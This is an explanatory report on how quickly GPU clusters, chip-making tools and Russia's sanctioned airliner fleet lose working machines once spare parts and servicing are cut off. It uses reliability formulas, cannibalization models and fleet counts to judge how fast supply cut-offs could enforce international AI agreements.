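# How long equipment lasts when spare parts and servicing are cut off: airliners, chip factories and AI clusters

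## What is lost when a supplier stops selling parts and servicing?

Sanctions and export controls, which governments use to keep particular countries and companies from obtaining advanced equipment, stop new deliveries almost at once. They have much less effect on the installed base, the machines an operator already has running when supply ends. Those machines keep working until something breaks that the operator cannot fix, and how long that takes varies enormously. Iran was still flying American F-14 fighters decades after the United States stopped supplying parts in 1979, while a chip-making machine that needs frequent recalibration may be out of tolerance within months.

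Complex machines need servicing long after the sale, which here means everything the maker continues to supply, including spare parts, visiting engineers, software updates and safety paperwork. Without it, the operator suffers attrition, the permanent loss of working machines net of repairs and replacements. The speed of attrition depends on which kinds of servicing the machine needs, how often its parts fail, and how many failures local staff can fix. This matters for AI policy because several proposed agreements on AI would punish a violator by cutting off its supplies.

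### What a supplier can withhold

Suppliers can withhold six things. The timings below assume ordinary stocks; an operator who expects sanctions can fill a warehouse first.

| Withheld | What the operator loses | When the loss begins to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Official confirmation that the machine is fit for use | At once for an airliner on foreign routes; hardly ever for a computer cluster |
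| Warranty replacement | A working unit in exchange for a failed one | At the first failure, though only as a cost if other sellers exist |
| Field engineers | Calibration, and diagnosis of faults that local staff cannot trace | At the next such fault or calibration |
| Consumables | Materials that normal running uses up, such as filters and chemicals | Weeks to months, when stocks run out |
| Spare parts | The means to repair a broken machine | Months to years, beginning with the part that fails fastest relative to its supply |
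| Software and firmware | Bug fixes, security patches, support for new uses | Usually slowly, because installed code keeps running |

A missing software update can take hardware out of service just as a missing part can. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. During that job, a firmware bug made a growing number of storage drives read-only. A customer the drive's maker still supports can get corrected firmware, but an operator under sanctions would have to write a workaround or remove the drives.

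Some industries need the maker's engineers much more than others. A chip factory, or fab, puts each wafer through 500 to 1,200 steps, according to *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Samsung's research arm in India. The fab's staff must keep nominally identical tools producing matching results, and ageing parts make those results diverge. The tools still run, but the factory's yield falls. AI clusters need less of this adjustment, but they can still need the maker for repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM's experience with its own AI clusters, where many failures required repair by the vendor.

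Governments can end sales and support on different dates. When the US restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in 2022, it let the company continue exports needed to support American customers of the A100 until March 1, 2023, according to a securities filing quoted by Gamers Nexus.

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, says it will not provide "service, support, or updates" for diverted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders in June 2026 that data centres built from smuggled products could not function without continuing support, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). Nvidia had earlier called building such data centres "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", in a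 statement carried by Export Compliance Daily's *1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025).

Nvidia sells support and is under political pressure over smuggling, so it has reasons to make this claim whether or not it is true. Reports from China suggest otherwise. DigiTimes' *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* describes local sellers who offer testing and after-sales support with restricted GPUs. Benzinga's *Chinese repair shops quietly keep smuggled Nvidia AI chips alive* gives a second-hand account of independent workshops repairing them. A repair trade is good evidence that technicians can fix some faults without Nvidia, and also that the chips break often enough to support the trade.

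### How engineers measure failure

A failure rate is the rate at which the units still working at a given moment are breaking down. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, defines it as

h(t) = f(t) / R(t)

where R(t) is the probability that a unit survives beyond time t, and f(t) is the probability density of failure at that time. Units that have already failed drop out of the calculation.

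For most products, a graph of the failure rate against age is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high, with many early failures due to flaws in manufacture or installation, and falls over several weeks to a few months. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's life, until materials wear out and it climbs again. A cluster that loses its supplier in its first month therefore has to get through the early failures without warranty replacements, whereas by its second year those failures are already over.

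Whether wear-out matters depends on the machine. Mechanical parts do wear out, and Reliability Analytics' *Bathtub Curve* notes that the only way to prevent such failures is to repair or replace the deteriorating part first, which a cut-off makes difficult. The same page, drawing on an old US military handbook, doubts that mainly electronic equipment reaches wear-out, because semiconductor devices have almost no short-term mechanism for it. This is some reason to expect a computer to outlast an aircraft engine under sanctions, but not a strong one. An AI server also contains connectors and fans or pumps, and modern AI chips run hot, which speeds up many of the chemical processes behind electronic failure. Direct evidence is also scarce. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* notes that engineers rarely have enough short-term and long-term data to fit a calibrated bathtub curve to a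 product.

An example in the NIST handbook shows how early data can mislead. A company makes car fuel pumps whose probability of failing by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t / 8,000)^1.5]

with t in hours of use. The exponent of 1.5 means that the failure rate rises with age. At 800 hours a year, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years. The same formula gives a loss of only 3% in the first year, and of almost 10% of the remaining pumps in the fifth. Anyone who watched the pumps for a year and assumed a constant rate would expect to lose about 15% in five years, half the true number.

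Makers and operators often quote reliability as a mean time between failures, the average number of running hours per failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the figure for Nvidia's H100 GPU at about 50,000 hours. A GPU that runs constantly works 8,760 hours a year, so

8,760 / 50,000 = 0.175 failures per GPU per year

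or an annual failure rate of about 17%. Strictly, the share of GPUs that fail at least once in the year is a little lower, 1 − e^(−0.175), or 16%, because some fail twice. (The abbreviation AFR can cause confusion here. In the computer industry it usually stands for annual failure rate, but NIST uses it for the average failure rate over any chosen interval.)

A mean time to failure of 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, is an average, and at a constant failure rate about 63% of chips fail sooner. Even at that average, one GPU fails about every half hour in an installation of 100,000.

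### Stopping a machine and destroying it

Epoch AI derived its 50,000-hour figure from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3.1 405B, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Meta's count includes software bugs and network faults, so not every interruption meant a dead chip. That distinction matters little to a company planning a training run, but a great deal to an operator who cannot buy replacements. If every interruption destroyed a GPU, the operator would lose 16% of its chips in the first year and 41% within three. If one in ten did, the losses would be under 2% and about 5%.

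Large training jobs are interrupted often because training is synchronous, meaning all the chips advance in step. When one GPU or server fails, the whole job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Salpekar and colleagues found that many of these interruptions at Meta left nothing permanently broken. Rebooting the affected servers usually cured faults in the operating system's kernel. For other faults, Meta's automated systems removed the server. Some faults recurred on the same machines, and 37 interruptions involving numerical errors came from just seven servers, so counting interruptions would overstate the number of bad machines in that group about fivefold.

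A server that Meta removes is not necessarily lost either, but recovering it may depend on the supplier. NIST distinguishes repairable systems, which technicians can restore by replacing parts or changing settings, from non-repairable populations, whose failed members are removed for good. It uses "failure rate" only for non-repairable populations and "repair rate" for repairable systems. A cut-off can turn a repairable machine into a non-repairable one without any change in the machine. An operator with a spare can replace a faulty memory module in an afternoon, but the same fault leaves the server dead if the operator has no spare and nobody who can repair the module. Whether a failure is permanent therefore depends on the operator's resources as well as the damage, so the annual rate of permanent failure under sanctions may differ from the rate the same cluster had before.

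Some faults degrade a machine without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, discusses "gray failures", in which a component keeps working at reduced speed. Synchronous training runs only as fast as its slowest part, so one such component can slow thousands of healthy chips until someone finds it. Similarly, a tool in a chip factory can drift slightly out of specification, which NIST counts as a failure just as it does a breakdown. Operators under sanctions can choose to keep using machines with such faults, so the number of machines running may overstate how much they produce.

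Some published estimates mix these categories. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the world's stock of computing power depreciates at a rate of 0.3 a year, based on the lifetimes of GPUs in a single supercomputer, Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019. Epoch AI's reassuring conclusion about scaling assumes resupply, so it does not apply to a cutoff. Epoch AI calculates that a million-GPU cluster with 20 server failures an hour needs only 480 idle spares if the operator can replace each failed server within a day. With no repairs or deliveries, those spares would run out in a day.

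### Three bodies of evidence

No country has yet lost all outside support for a large AI cluster and published the results, so any estimate has to be based on similar cases.

Since 2022 Western suppliers have refused parts and support to Russian airlines, which fly mostly Airbus and Boeing aircraft. The airlines' response shows how determined operators cope with a broad cut-off. They buy parts through third countries and cannibalize some aircraft, stripping them of working parts to keep others flying. Their experience can't be used to estimate a failure rate for chips, because aircraft wear mechanically and have to pass inspections on a fixed schedule. Grounding one airliner also doesn't stop the rest of the fleet.

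China's chip factories rely on foreign tools, including immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuit patterns through a film of water and are made mainly by the Dutch company ASML. Toolmakers have withdrawn their engineers from some factories and continued to serve others. These withdrawals are the best evidence on what happens when skilled people leave and the machines stay. But the restrictions have been partial, and the comparison with AI clusters is imperfect because a chip factory uses up chemicals and parts every day, while an AI cluster in normal operation needs little besides electricity and cooling.

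Failure records from large GPU clusters come from companies that could get replacements, unlike an operator under sanctions. These companies had good reason to remove suspect parts early, and Salpekar and colleagues credit "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs" with some of the improvement in their own figures. An operator without spares would keep many of those GPUs in use, which suggests that the records overstate losses under sanctions. They may also understate them, because the clusters were young and the manufacturer was still repairing what broke.

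### Why the speed matters

Several plans for international agreements on AI rely on cutting off supplies as a punishment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists sanctions and export controls among the possible responses to a serious violation. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let its executive council call for sanctions, and aims to settle disputes within hours or days. The plans focus more on new machines than on the upkeep of old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals into categories. Three of the eight include export controls on AI chips and two include controls on fab equipment, but the paper has no category for spare parts or servicing.

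Built-in controls would let enforcers disable chips faster than cutting off parts and servicing would. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips need to operate, or making the chips deactivate themselves. Chips already in use mostly lack such features, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they will "remain operational for a substantial transition period". Unless enforcers seized or attacked those chips, they would have to wait for them to fail.

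*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time an enforcer might have if a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause AI development. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to detect this and respond before the follower catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it resumes after one year, and 5.74 months if it resumes after two. The time shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause while the capability gap stays the same. An alarm ten months after a breach at month 12 would therefore come too late.

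These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, in which Gan envisages the leader responding by restarting its own programme, without having to wait for anything to break. Withholding parts works only as fast as the violator's machines fail. If a cluster stays useful for two years without its supplier, the cut-off cannot undo a breach that succeeds in six to twelve months, although the prospect of it might still discourage a government thinking further ahead. An embargo on new chips has a more immediate effect in the same model. The response time shrinks because computing power grows, so an embargo that stopped a chip-importing violator's growth would slow that shrinkage even if none of its existing chips ever failed.

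## How much time does stripping some machines for parts buy?

An operator that can no longer buy parts still has a large supply in its broken-down machines. A machine stopped by one failed part usually has little else wrong with it, so mechanics can use its other parts to repair similar machines. Russian airlines have done this since 2022, and armed forces do it routinely. How long this keeps the remaining machines running depends mainly on whether failures are spread across many kinds of part or concentrated in one.

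### The basic formulas

Suppose each machine needs one unit each of several parts, which fail independently at constant annual rates r1, r2 and so on, and no replacements arrive. If nobody moves parts between machines, a machine works only while all of its own parts do. The survival probabilities multiply, so the rates add up, and the share of the fleet still working after t years is

exp[−(r1 + r2 + …) × t]

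If mechanics can move parts freely, the fleet becomes one pool, and the operator can assemble as many machines as it has surviving units of the scarcest part. The share is then

exp[−(largest r) × t]

The part with the largest rate is the limiting part. Failures of the other parts don't put any more machines out of service, because the machines already idle for lack of the limiting part hold more of every other part than the fleet needs.

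In a fleet of 1,000 machines with two critical parts, A and B, each failing at a rate of 10% a year, about 95 machines have a broken A after one year and about 95 have a broken B. Nine of these have both parts broken, so 181 machines have stopped and 819 still run. The fleet still has 905 good As and 905 good Bs, though. Moving the good Bs from the 86 machines that lack only A to the 86 that lack only B brings the number running back up to 905.

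| | Yearly loss rate | Working after 1 year | Working after 5 years | Falls to 80% after | Falls to 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swapping | 20% | 82% | 37% | 1.1 years | 3.5 years |
| Perfect swapping | 10% | 90% | 61% | 2.2 years | 6.9 years |

Swapping doubles the time in this example because the two parts fail equally often. In general, it multiplies the time the fleet takes to fall to any given level by the sum of the parts' failure rates divided by the largest rate. With twenty parts each failing at 1% a year, the factor is twenty. With one part failing at 10% a year and another at 1%, the factor is only 1.1, and swapping delays the fleet's fall to 80% by about two and a half months.

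This approach goes back to *Cannibalization in multicomponent systems and the theory of reliability* (Hirsch, Meisner and Boll, 1968). In that model, as described in *The reliability of multicomponent systems subject to cannibalization* (Simon, 1972), when no spare is available, the shortage is moved to the location where it does the least harm. These early models relied on a "minimum condition", the assumption that a single type of component determines how well the whole system performs (Mangara, 2015, *On Some Methods of Reliability Improvement of Engineering Systems*). The fleet formula above applies the same condition to a fleet. *Generalized multicomponent systems under cannibalization* (Hochberg, 1973) extended the theory to parts that can work at several levels of partial performance, which suits machines that slow down before they stop.

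The formulas give averages for large fleets. In a small fleet, chance will usually leave one part scarcer than the other, and the scarcer part limits how many machines can run. With ten machines and the same two parts, perfect swapping leaves an average of about 8.6 working after a year, compared with 8.2 without swapping and the formula's 9.0. The gain from swapping is less than half what the formula predicts.

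### What a stock of spares adds

Spare parts postpone the start of the decline. As long as the stock lasts, every failed unit gets a replacement and the fleet stays at full strength, so a stock lasts for roughly its size divided by the yearly loss. For 1,000 machines and a part that fails at 10% a year, the yearly loss is 100 units, and 200 spares last two years. After that the fleet shrinks as before. If s is the stock as a share of the fleet, the time until only a share x of the machines still works is

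t = [s + ln(1/x)] / (largest r)

With perfect swapping and a 20% stock of both A and B, the working fleet falls to 80% of its original size after 4.2 years and to 50% after 8.9 years. Since ln(1/0.8) is 0.22, an operator that can accept losing a fifth of its machines gains about as much time as one that buys spares for 22% of them.

The stock of spares has to include the part that will run short. If the operator holds 200 spares of A and none of B, the supply of working Bs still shrinks by 10% a year and, with perfect swapping, the spares of A add no time. Forecasting which part will run short is therefore as important as the size of the stock.

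How long spares last is harder to predict for a small fleet. A stock of 200 spares for 1,000 machines will run out within a few months of the two-year mark, because random variation largely averages out over 200 failures. Two spares for ten machines also last two years on average, but the standard deviation is about 1.4 years.

Operators who expect to reorder parts keep much smaller stocks of spares. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016), which concerns particle accelerators, recommends at least one spare for everything breakable, and more than one where delivery takes about as long as the average interval between failures across all the installed units. For 1,000 units with an average life of ten years, that interval is under four days. After a complete cut-off, no new parts arrive, so the operator needs a spare in stock for every failure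 it wants to cover.

Spare parts that won't be needed during a given period don't keep more machines running in that period. Diaz, Muñoz-Añasco and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation model for the study of maintenance actions*, simulated ten identical vehicles on a fixed route for a year. With half the normal starting stock of spares, median availability was 94.1% without swapping parts between vehicles and 98.3% with swapping. With the normal stock, it was 99.8% even without swapping, and doubling the stock raised it only to 99.9%.

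### Evidence that swapping works

The closest thing to a direct test is a controlled experiment the US Army ran in 1987 with similar helicopter units. *Military Aircraft* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the results. When the Army made units stop taking parts from some helicopters to repair others, their readiness fell by more than 25%, and it recovered when they resumed. The Army never repeated the experiment, and the units were still receiving new parts, so it measures how much the practice helps when parts are delayed, not how long it could keep a fleet flying after supplies stop.

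A simple model shows why taking parts from other aircraft covers delays in supply so well. *A Model to Study* (Hoover, Jondrow and colleagues, 2002) defines an aircraft's readiness as its average time in working order divided by the sum of that time, the repair time and the wait for parts. In its example, an aircraft works for one day between failures and takes a tenth of a day to repair. Three-quarters of the parts it needs are on the shelf, and the rest take five days to arrive. If mechanics take no parts from other aircraft, the average wait is 1.25 days and readiness is 1/(1 + 0.1 + 1.25), or 43%. If they get a little over half of the missing parts that way, readiness rises to 60%. If they get all of them that way, it rises to 91%.

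These figures don't count the donors as part of the fleet. If a tenth of the fleet serves as donors, Hoover and colleagues' correction reduces the 60% to 54%. The figures also depend on a donor always having the needed part, which is a reasonable assumption for a squadron waiting five days for a delivery. After a permanent cut-off, though, the donors gradually run out of parts, and the share of the fleet serving as donors keeps growing.

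The simulation by Diaz and colleagues includes the time needed to remove parts, and its gains are smaller. When new parts arrived 30 days late, an average of 88.9% of the vehicles were fit to run over the year without swapping parts, and 94.1% with swapping. The benefit was smaller in a fleet of five, as expected from the small-fleet arithmetic above.

Military planners have relied on swapping parts between aircraft when they expected supplies to stop temporarily. According to *Estimating Aircraft Recoverable Spares Requirements with Cannibalization of Designated Items* (Gaver, Isaacson and Abell, 1993), the US Air Force calculated its war stocks by assuming that mechanics could concentrate all shortages in as few aircraft as possible. It did not assume this for its peacetime stocks. The paper recommended a compromise for peacetime, with planners counting on swapping only for parts that mechanics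 can remove easily.

### Where perfect swapping breaks down

#### Parts that cannot move

Some parts are too awkward to remove. Mangara contrasts an aircraft's wing spar, which nobody would move, with an easily moved fuse. Hoover and colleagues cite an estimate that about 25% of the parts on an F-16 fighter are hard to cannibalize. If any immovable part fails, the machine is useful only as a donor, so the immovable parts together behave like a single part whose failure rate is the sum of theirs.

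Parts that technicians cannot move between machines can remove most of the benefit of stripping. If a machine has twenty parts that each fail at 1% a year, the fleet falls to 80% of its original size after 1.1 years without swapping and after 22 years with perfect swapping. If five of the twenty parts cannot move, they act as one part failing at 5% a year, and the fleet reaches 80% after 4.5 years. For a GPU server, the gain likewise depends on which components technicians can detach and reuse.

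#### Labour

A normal repair has two steps, removing the failed part and installing a new one. Cannibalization adds two more, removing the part from a donor machine and later installing a replacement there. GAO found that the US Navy and Air Force reported about 850,000 cannibalizations in fiscal years 1996 to 2000. These took 5.3 million extra hours, the equivalent of more than 500 full-time mechanics for five years. In 2000, each cannibalization added about 5.2 hours in the Navy and 7.2 in the Air Force. The real totals were higher, since a Navy group estimated that as many as half of the Navy's cannibalizations went unreported.

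An operator under a complete cut-off never receives a replacement part for the donor, so it skips the fourth step. Whether the remaining work matters depends on how often parts break. In the two-part example, mechanics would make 86 swaps across 1,000 machines in the first year. Even at 7.2 hours each, the swaps would take about a third of one mechanic's working year. The B-1B bomber, by contrast, needed about 85 cannibalizations for every 100 flights.

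Fisher and Brennan (1986), in *The performance of cannibalization policies in a maintenance system*, found that stripping machines for parts whenever possible worked poorly unless the maintenance staff had plenty of slack or swaps were much quicker than repairs. They thought this cast doubt on the assumption in many published models that mechanics always swap parts when they can. The finding applies most to machines that break often and have few qualified mechanics.

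#### Damage on removal

Parts can break as mechanics take them out. Suppose this happens to a share d of them, and both parts in the two-part example fail at rate r. Each part type then loses units to botched removals as well as to ordinary failures, and the fleet shrinks at a yearly rate of

2r / (2 − d)

If one removal in five destroys the part, the loss rate rises from 10% to 11.1%, and 57% of the fleet still works after five years instead of 61%. If half of the removals destroy the part, 51% still works. At these rates, damage to the parts themselves reduces the working fleet only modestly.

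Damage to the components around the part may be worse. Air Force staff told GAO that taking out a cockpit gauge also means taking out its wiring harness, which wears out if they do it repeatedly. In another case, mechanics removed or reinstalled one component 16 times in six days across four Navy jamming aircraft. A used part may also fail sooner than a new one. The formulas leave this out because they assume a constant failure rate, which would make a used part as good as a new one. That assumption is wrong for parts that wear out.

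#### Donors that never return

US military guidance said that, as far as possible, a cannibalized aircraft should not stay grounded for more than 30 consecutive days. GAO found one that had not flown for more than 300 days, lacked 111 parts and needed over 1,000 hours of work. Four F/A-18 fighters had been grounded for between 903 and 1,756 days. One was missing more than 400 parts, and a depot estimated that reassembling it would cost $568,000 if the squadron supplied the missing parts.

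Stripped donor aircraft do not speed up the decline during a complete cut-off, since the formula already counts them as lost. They matter when some parts get through or supplies resume, because a donor needs a long list of parts and months of work, while an aircraft that lacks one pump can return to service as soon as a smuggled pump arrives. Operators with a working supply chain avoid stripping one aircraft so heavily by rotating their donors. At two US Air Force bases, each squadron provided a donor aircraft in turn, but rotation depends on new parts arriving to restore the previous donor.

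#### Fixed service lives

Some parts must be removed after a set age or amount of use, whatever their condition. If a part has a ten-year limit and the ages in the fleet are evenly spread, a tenth of the original parts expire each year, leaving 90% after one year, 50% after five and none after ten. If parts instead failed at a constant rate of 10% a year, 90% would be left after one year, 61% after five and 37% after ten. The two cases look almost the same in the first year, when outsiders are most likely to be trying to estimate how fast a sanctioned fleet is shrinking.

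If an operator bought all its machines at once and a part has a fixed service life, every machine will need a replacement at about the same time. Stripping some machines for parts then helps little, because their parts are just as old. If the limit is set in hours of use, the operator can make the parts last more years by running fewer machines at a time. It can also run parts past the limit and accept the risk, if no regulator stops it.

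#### Defects shared by the whole fleet

Identical machines of the same age can also wear out together even without a formal limit. In the simulation by Diaz and colleagues, all ten vehicles started new and had the same failure pattern. Even with swapping, the share fit to run fell at times to 30–40% between about 6,800 and 8,000 hours, although it averaged 94.1% over the year. This was probably because the vehicles needed the same parts at the same time.

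Design and manufacturing faults have the same effect. In 1999 Army mechanics found a cracked gear in the transmission of a Chinook helicopter, and the Army grounded the entire fleet until it could replace the gears. Stripping some of the helicopters for gears would not have helped, because those gears were suspect too. According to GAO, 75 transmissions were still on back order in March 2001, even though the manufacturer was supplying parts.

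A stock of spares can run out early if it was sized using an outdated failure rate. Failures of a skid detector on the Air Force's C-5 transport rose by 50%, and the spares ran out before the Air Force could order more. The same rise would use up a two-year stock in sixteen months. For an operator with no supplier, it could also mean that a part nobody had worried about limits how long the equipment can run.

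## How fast has Russia's airline fleet shrunk since 2022?

Russian airlines have lost the use of about 4% of their foreign-made aircraft a year since 2022, by the broadest measure the published counts allow. Their cut-off has been less severe than the one the cannibalization formulas describe, because parts kept arriving through other countries.

### The starting point

Russia had 1,290 civil aircraft in use in late February 2022, according to *Turbulent Times*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Dagaeva, 2023). About 900 (70%) were foreign-made, and these carried 95% of the country's air traffic. Within days of the invasion of Ukraine, the airlines lost their leasing contracts, technical support for their foreign aircraft, foreign software and insurance. Sanctions also banned supplying them with aircraft or spare parts.

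Foreign leasing companies owned most of the Western jets and impounded 77 of them. The Russian government let the airlines re-register the rest in Russia instead of returning them. This kept them flying, but mostly on domestic routes, because other countries treat an aircraft with two registrations as a safety risk. Even China and Turkey refused to admit them.

The 77 impounded jets were not lost to wear, so they should not count as attrition. Without them, the airlines began with about 1,213 aircraft, about 826 of them foreign-made.

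Scheduled inspections were the most predictable problem. Airliners need a "C check" every 18 to 24 months and a much deeper "D check" every 6 to 12 years (Volokita 2025, *Russian airlines lost 58 aircraft in one year*). After Boeing and Airbus left, Russian airlines had to find other ways to get these checks done.

### What the counts imply

Most official figures come from Dmitry Yadrov, the head of Rosaviatsia, Russia's aviation regulator. In October 2025 he said that the 76 airlines operating 99% of flights had 1,135 aircraft, 1,088 of them in use, according to Interfax's *Federal Air Transport Agency expects over 300 airplanes, 200 helicopters to retire* (2025). The Moscow Times (2026) puts the foreign-made share at 67%, or about 760 aircraft.

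Yadrov had said earlier that airlines wrote off 58 aircraft in 2024 and received four new ones, leaving 1,138 (*Russian airlines decommissioned 58 aircraft due to the impossibility of repair*, www1.ru, 2025, citing Interfax). By those figures, the fleet was about 1,192 at the start of 2024.

The most recent independent count is in *Великий почин* (June 2026), a report by the Russian business daily Kommersant. Using flight-tracking services, Kommersant found that 130 of the 673 aircraft at the 11 largest airlines, or 19.3%, were idle. Up to 10% is normal in the summer season. If the excess of 9.3 percentage points applied to all 760 foreign-made aircraft, about 71 more of them were out of service than usual.

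The table converts these figures into yearly losses, assuming that a constant proportion of the fleet disappears each year.

| Measure | Start | End | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All airline aircraft | 1,213 in February 2022 | 1,135 in October 2025 | 1.8% |
| Foreign-made aircraft | 826 in February 2022 | 760 in October 2025 | 2.3% |
| Aircraft in use | 1,213 in February 2022 | 1,088 in October 2025 | 3.0% |
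| Foreign-made aircraft, minus the extra idle ones | 826 in February 2022 | 689 in June 2026 | 4.2% |
| Write-offs during 2024 | 1,192 in January 2024 | 58 written off | 4.9% |
| All airline aircraft during 2025 | 1,138 in March | 1,135 in October | 0.5% |

The 4.2% figure is the best guide to how fast airlines are losing usable Western aircraft, because it counts as lost the jets that airlines still list but do not fly. It is also the least certain, because it applies results from a sample of large airlines to the whole foreign-made fleet and assumes that this fleet didn't shrink between October 2025 and June 2026. At that rate, the fleet would fall to 80% of its 2022 size after a little over five years.

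### Why the rates differ

The 4.9% and 0.5% rates differ mostly because the first counts gross losses and the second counts net losses. Yadrov attributed some of the 58 write-offs in 2024 to accidents. The 2025 change is net of any aircraft that airlines added or brought out of storage. It also covers only seven months, and airlines may delay the paperwork for writing off an aircraft that hasn't flown for years.

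It isn't clear whether all 58 were passenger aircraft, as Volokita says, because www1.ru says only "aircraft". In www1.ru's English version, one of the reasons Yadrov gave was a "lack of resources", probably a translation of the Russian *resurs*, the service life permitted for an aircraft or part. If so, some of the aircraft reached a fixed limit rather than breaking down.

Yadrov's count of 47 idle aircraft and Kommersant's count of 130 cover different sets of aircraft. Yadrov's figure must leave out aircraft in routine maintenance, because it implies an idle share of 4%, well below the normal 10%. www1.ru (2025) describes the 47 as aircraft with faults that the airlines cannot repair because foreign companies refuse to help. Kommersant's count includes aircraft that will fly again after a long wait for parts or a place in a workshop.

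Outside analysts can't easily check either number, because Rosaviatsia no longer publishes its aircraft register, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia revealed to have built just 7 of the 108 passenger planes* (2024). Later reports don't provide new counts. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported in October that nearly a fifth of the largest airlines' aircraft were grounded. This is the June figure, as the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz's *Rusko odstavilo až pětinu letadel, kvůli sankcím se nedostane k náhradním dílům* shows by giving the same 130 of 673 aircraft.

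### Some airlines and aircraft fared much worse

Individual airlines differ widely from the average. The shares below, except Azur Air's, come from Mail.ru's *В России не используется пятая часть авиапарка из-за проблем с обслуживанием*, a summary of the Kommersant article. Vidra reports in *Sanctions Ground Fifth of Russian Aviation Fleet* that Azur Air was flying only six of its 23 aircraft.

| Airline | Share of fleet idle, June 2026 |
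|---|---|
| Pobeda (Aeroflot group) | 0% |
| Aeroflot | 4% |
| Utair | 15% |
| Ural Airlines | 20% |
| Rossiya (Aeroflot group) | 22% |
| Smartavia | 23% |
| S7 | 32% |
| Nordwind | 44% |
| Azur Air | 74% |

The state-controlled Aeroflot group had 37 of its 349 aircraft idle, or 11%, which is close to normal. The other large airlines had 93 of 322 idle, or 29%. All of them faced the same sanctions, so something else must explain the difference. Dagaeva wrote in 2023 that Aeroflot had a good spare-parts supply system, and that larger carriers had young fleets, skilled staff and their own technical centres. Government money probably helped too. The state spent about $4.5 billion supporting the industry in 2022, including the purchase of Aeroflot shares.

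Engine trouble has grounded many of the idle aircraft. About 32 of S7's were from the Airbus A320neo family, which Vidra attributes to engine problems and parts shortages. These jets make up a quarter of all the idle aircraft in the Kommersant count, and without them the idle share at the 11 airlines would be about 15%. Sanctions are only part of the cause, because defects in one of the engine types on these jets have also grounded aircraft at airlines with full access to parts. But S7 cannot send its engines back to the maker, and stripping other A320neos for parts doesn't help much when they all have the same problem. Azur Air's aircraft stopped flying after serious engine faults led the regulator to order inspections.

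Wide-body jets, the large aircraft used on long routes, have also done badly. Of the 30 that Kommersant lists outside Aeroflot itself, 21 were idle. But the number in service had already fallen by 48% in 2022, according to *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation*, an Oliver Wyman analysis by Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni, which attributes the fall to the loss of most international business. An airline with nowhere to fly a large jet has little reason to use scarce parts on it, so the large share of idle jets doesn't prove that wide-bodies are harder to maintain.

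The next type in trouble may be Russia's own regional airliner, the Superjet 100. The French company Safran made key parts for its SaM146 engine and serviced the engine until 2022. Russian airlines fly about 160 Superjets, 78 of them at Rossiya. The manufacturer, United Aircraft Corporation, has predicted that almost all of them will retire by 2030 as their engines reach the end of their permitted lives, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosyjskie linie mają poważny problem. Setki SSJ-100 mogą wypaść z floty*.

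Fitting the Superjet with a Russian replacement engine, the PD-8, means changing the engine housings, pylons, wing structure and wiring. Kommersant's sources put the cost at 2.1 to 2.3 billion roubles per aircraft. Others thought this too low, since each aircraft needs two engines and a single PD-8 already cost more than a billion roubles two years earlier. Aeroflot's chief executive, Sergei Alexandrovsky, said the fleet would gradually be retired without subsidies for new engines. The Superjet's current engine has a fixed service life, which limits how long the aircraft can fly without a replacement. Kommersant's sources expect conditions to worsen from 2027 as more aircraft, above all Superjets, reach such limits.

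### Forecasts and what happened

Most forecasts of collapse have been wrong so far. In March 2023 Dagaeva reported a forecast that Russia would have only 70% of its foreign-made aircraft left by 2025. In October 2025 it still had about 84%, even counting the 77 impounded jets as losses. Odessa Journal's *Over the course of a year, Russian airlines have lost nearly 60* quotes an aviation safety expert who said early that year that 2025 might be the last year for most foreign-made aircraft in Russia. The following summer, four-fifths of the aircraft at the largest airlines were flying.

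According to the same article, Oliver Wyman predicted that the Russian fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast by Stewart and colleagues, who expected the fleet in 2033 to be 25% smaller than in January 2022. They found that the fleet in service had already shrunk by 17% during 2022, so their forecast implies a further decline of only about 10% over the following decade, or 1% a year. It probably allows for some new Russian aircraft.

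Their forecast has held up well. Yadrov's figure of 1,088 aircraft in use in October 2025 is 16% lower than Dagaeva's 1,290. The sources count aircraft differently, but together they suggest that most of the decline happened in the first year, when airlines lost the impounded jets and much of their international network. Extrapolating from 2022 would have predicted a far smaller fleet than Russia had three years later.

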